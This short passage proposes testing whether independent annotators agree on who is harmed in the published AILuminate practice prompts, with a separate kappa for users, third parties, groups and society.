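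Nobody seems to have tested whether people would agree on who is harmed in AILuminate's prompts. MLCommons has published 1,200 prompts, a tenth of the practice set, so two people could label these independently and calculate a separate kappa for users, third parties, groups and society.
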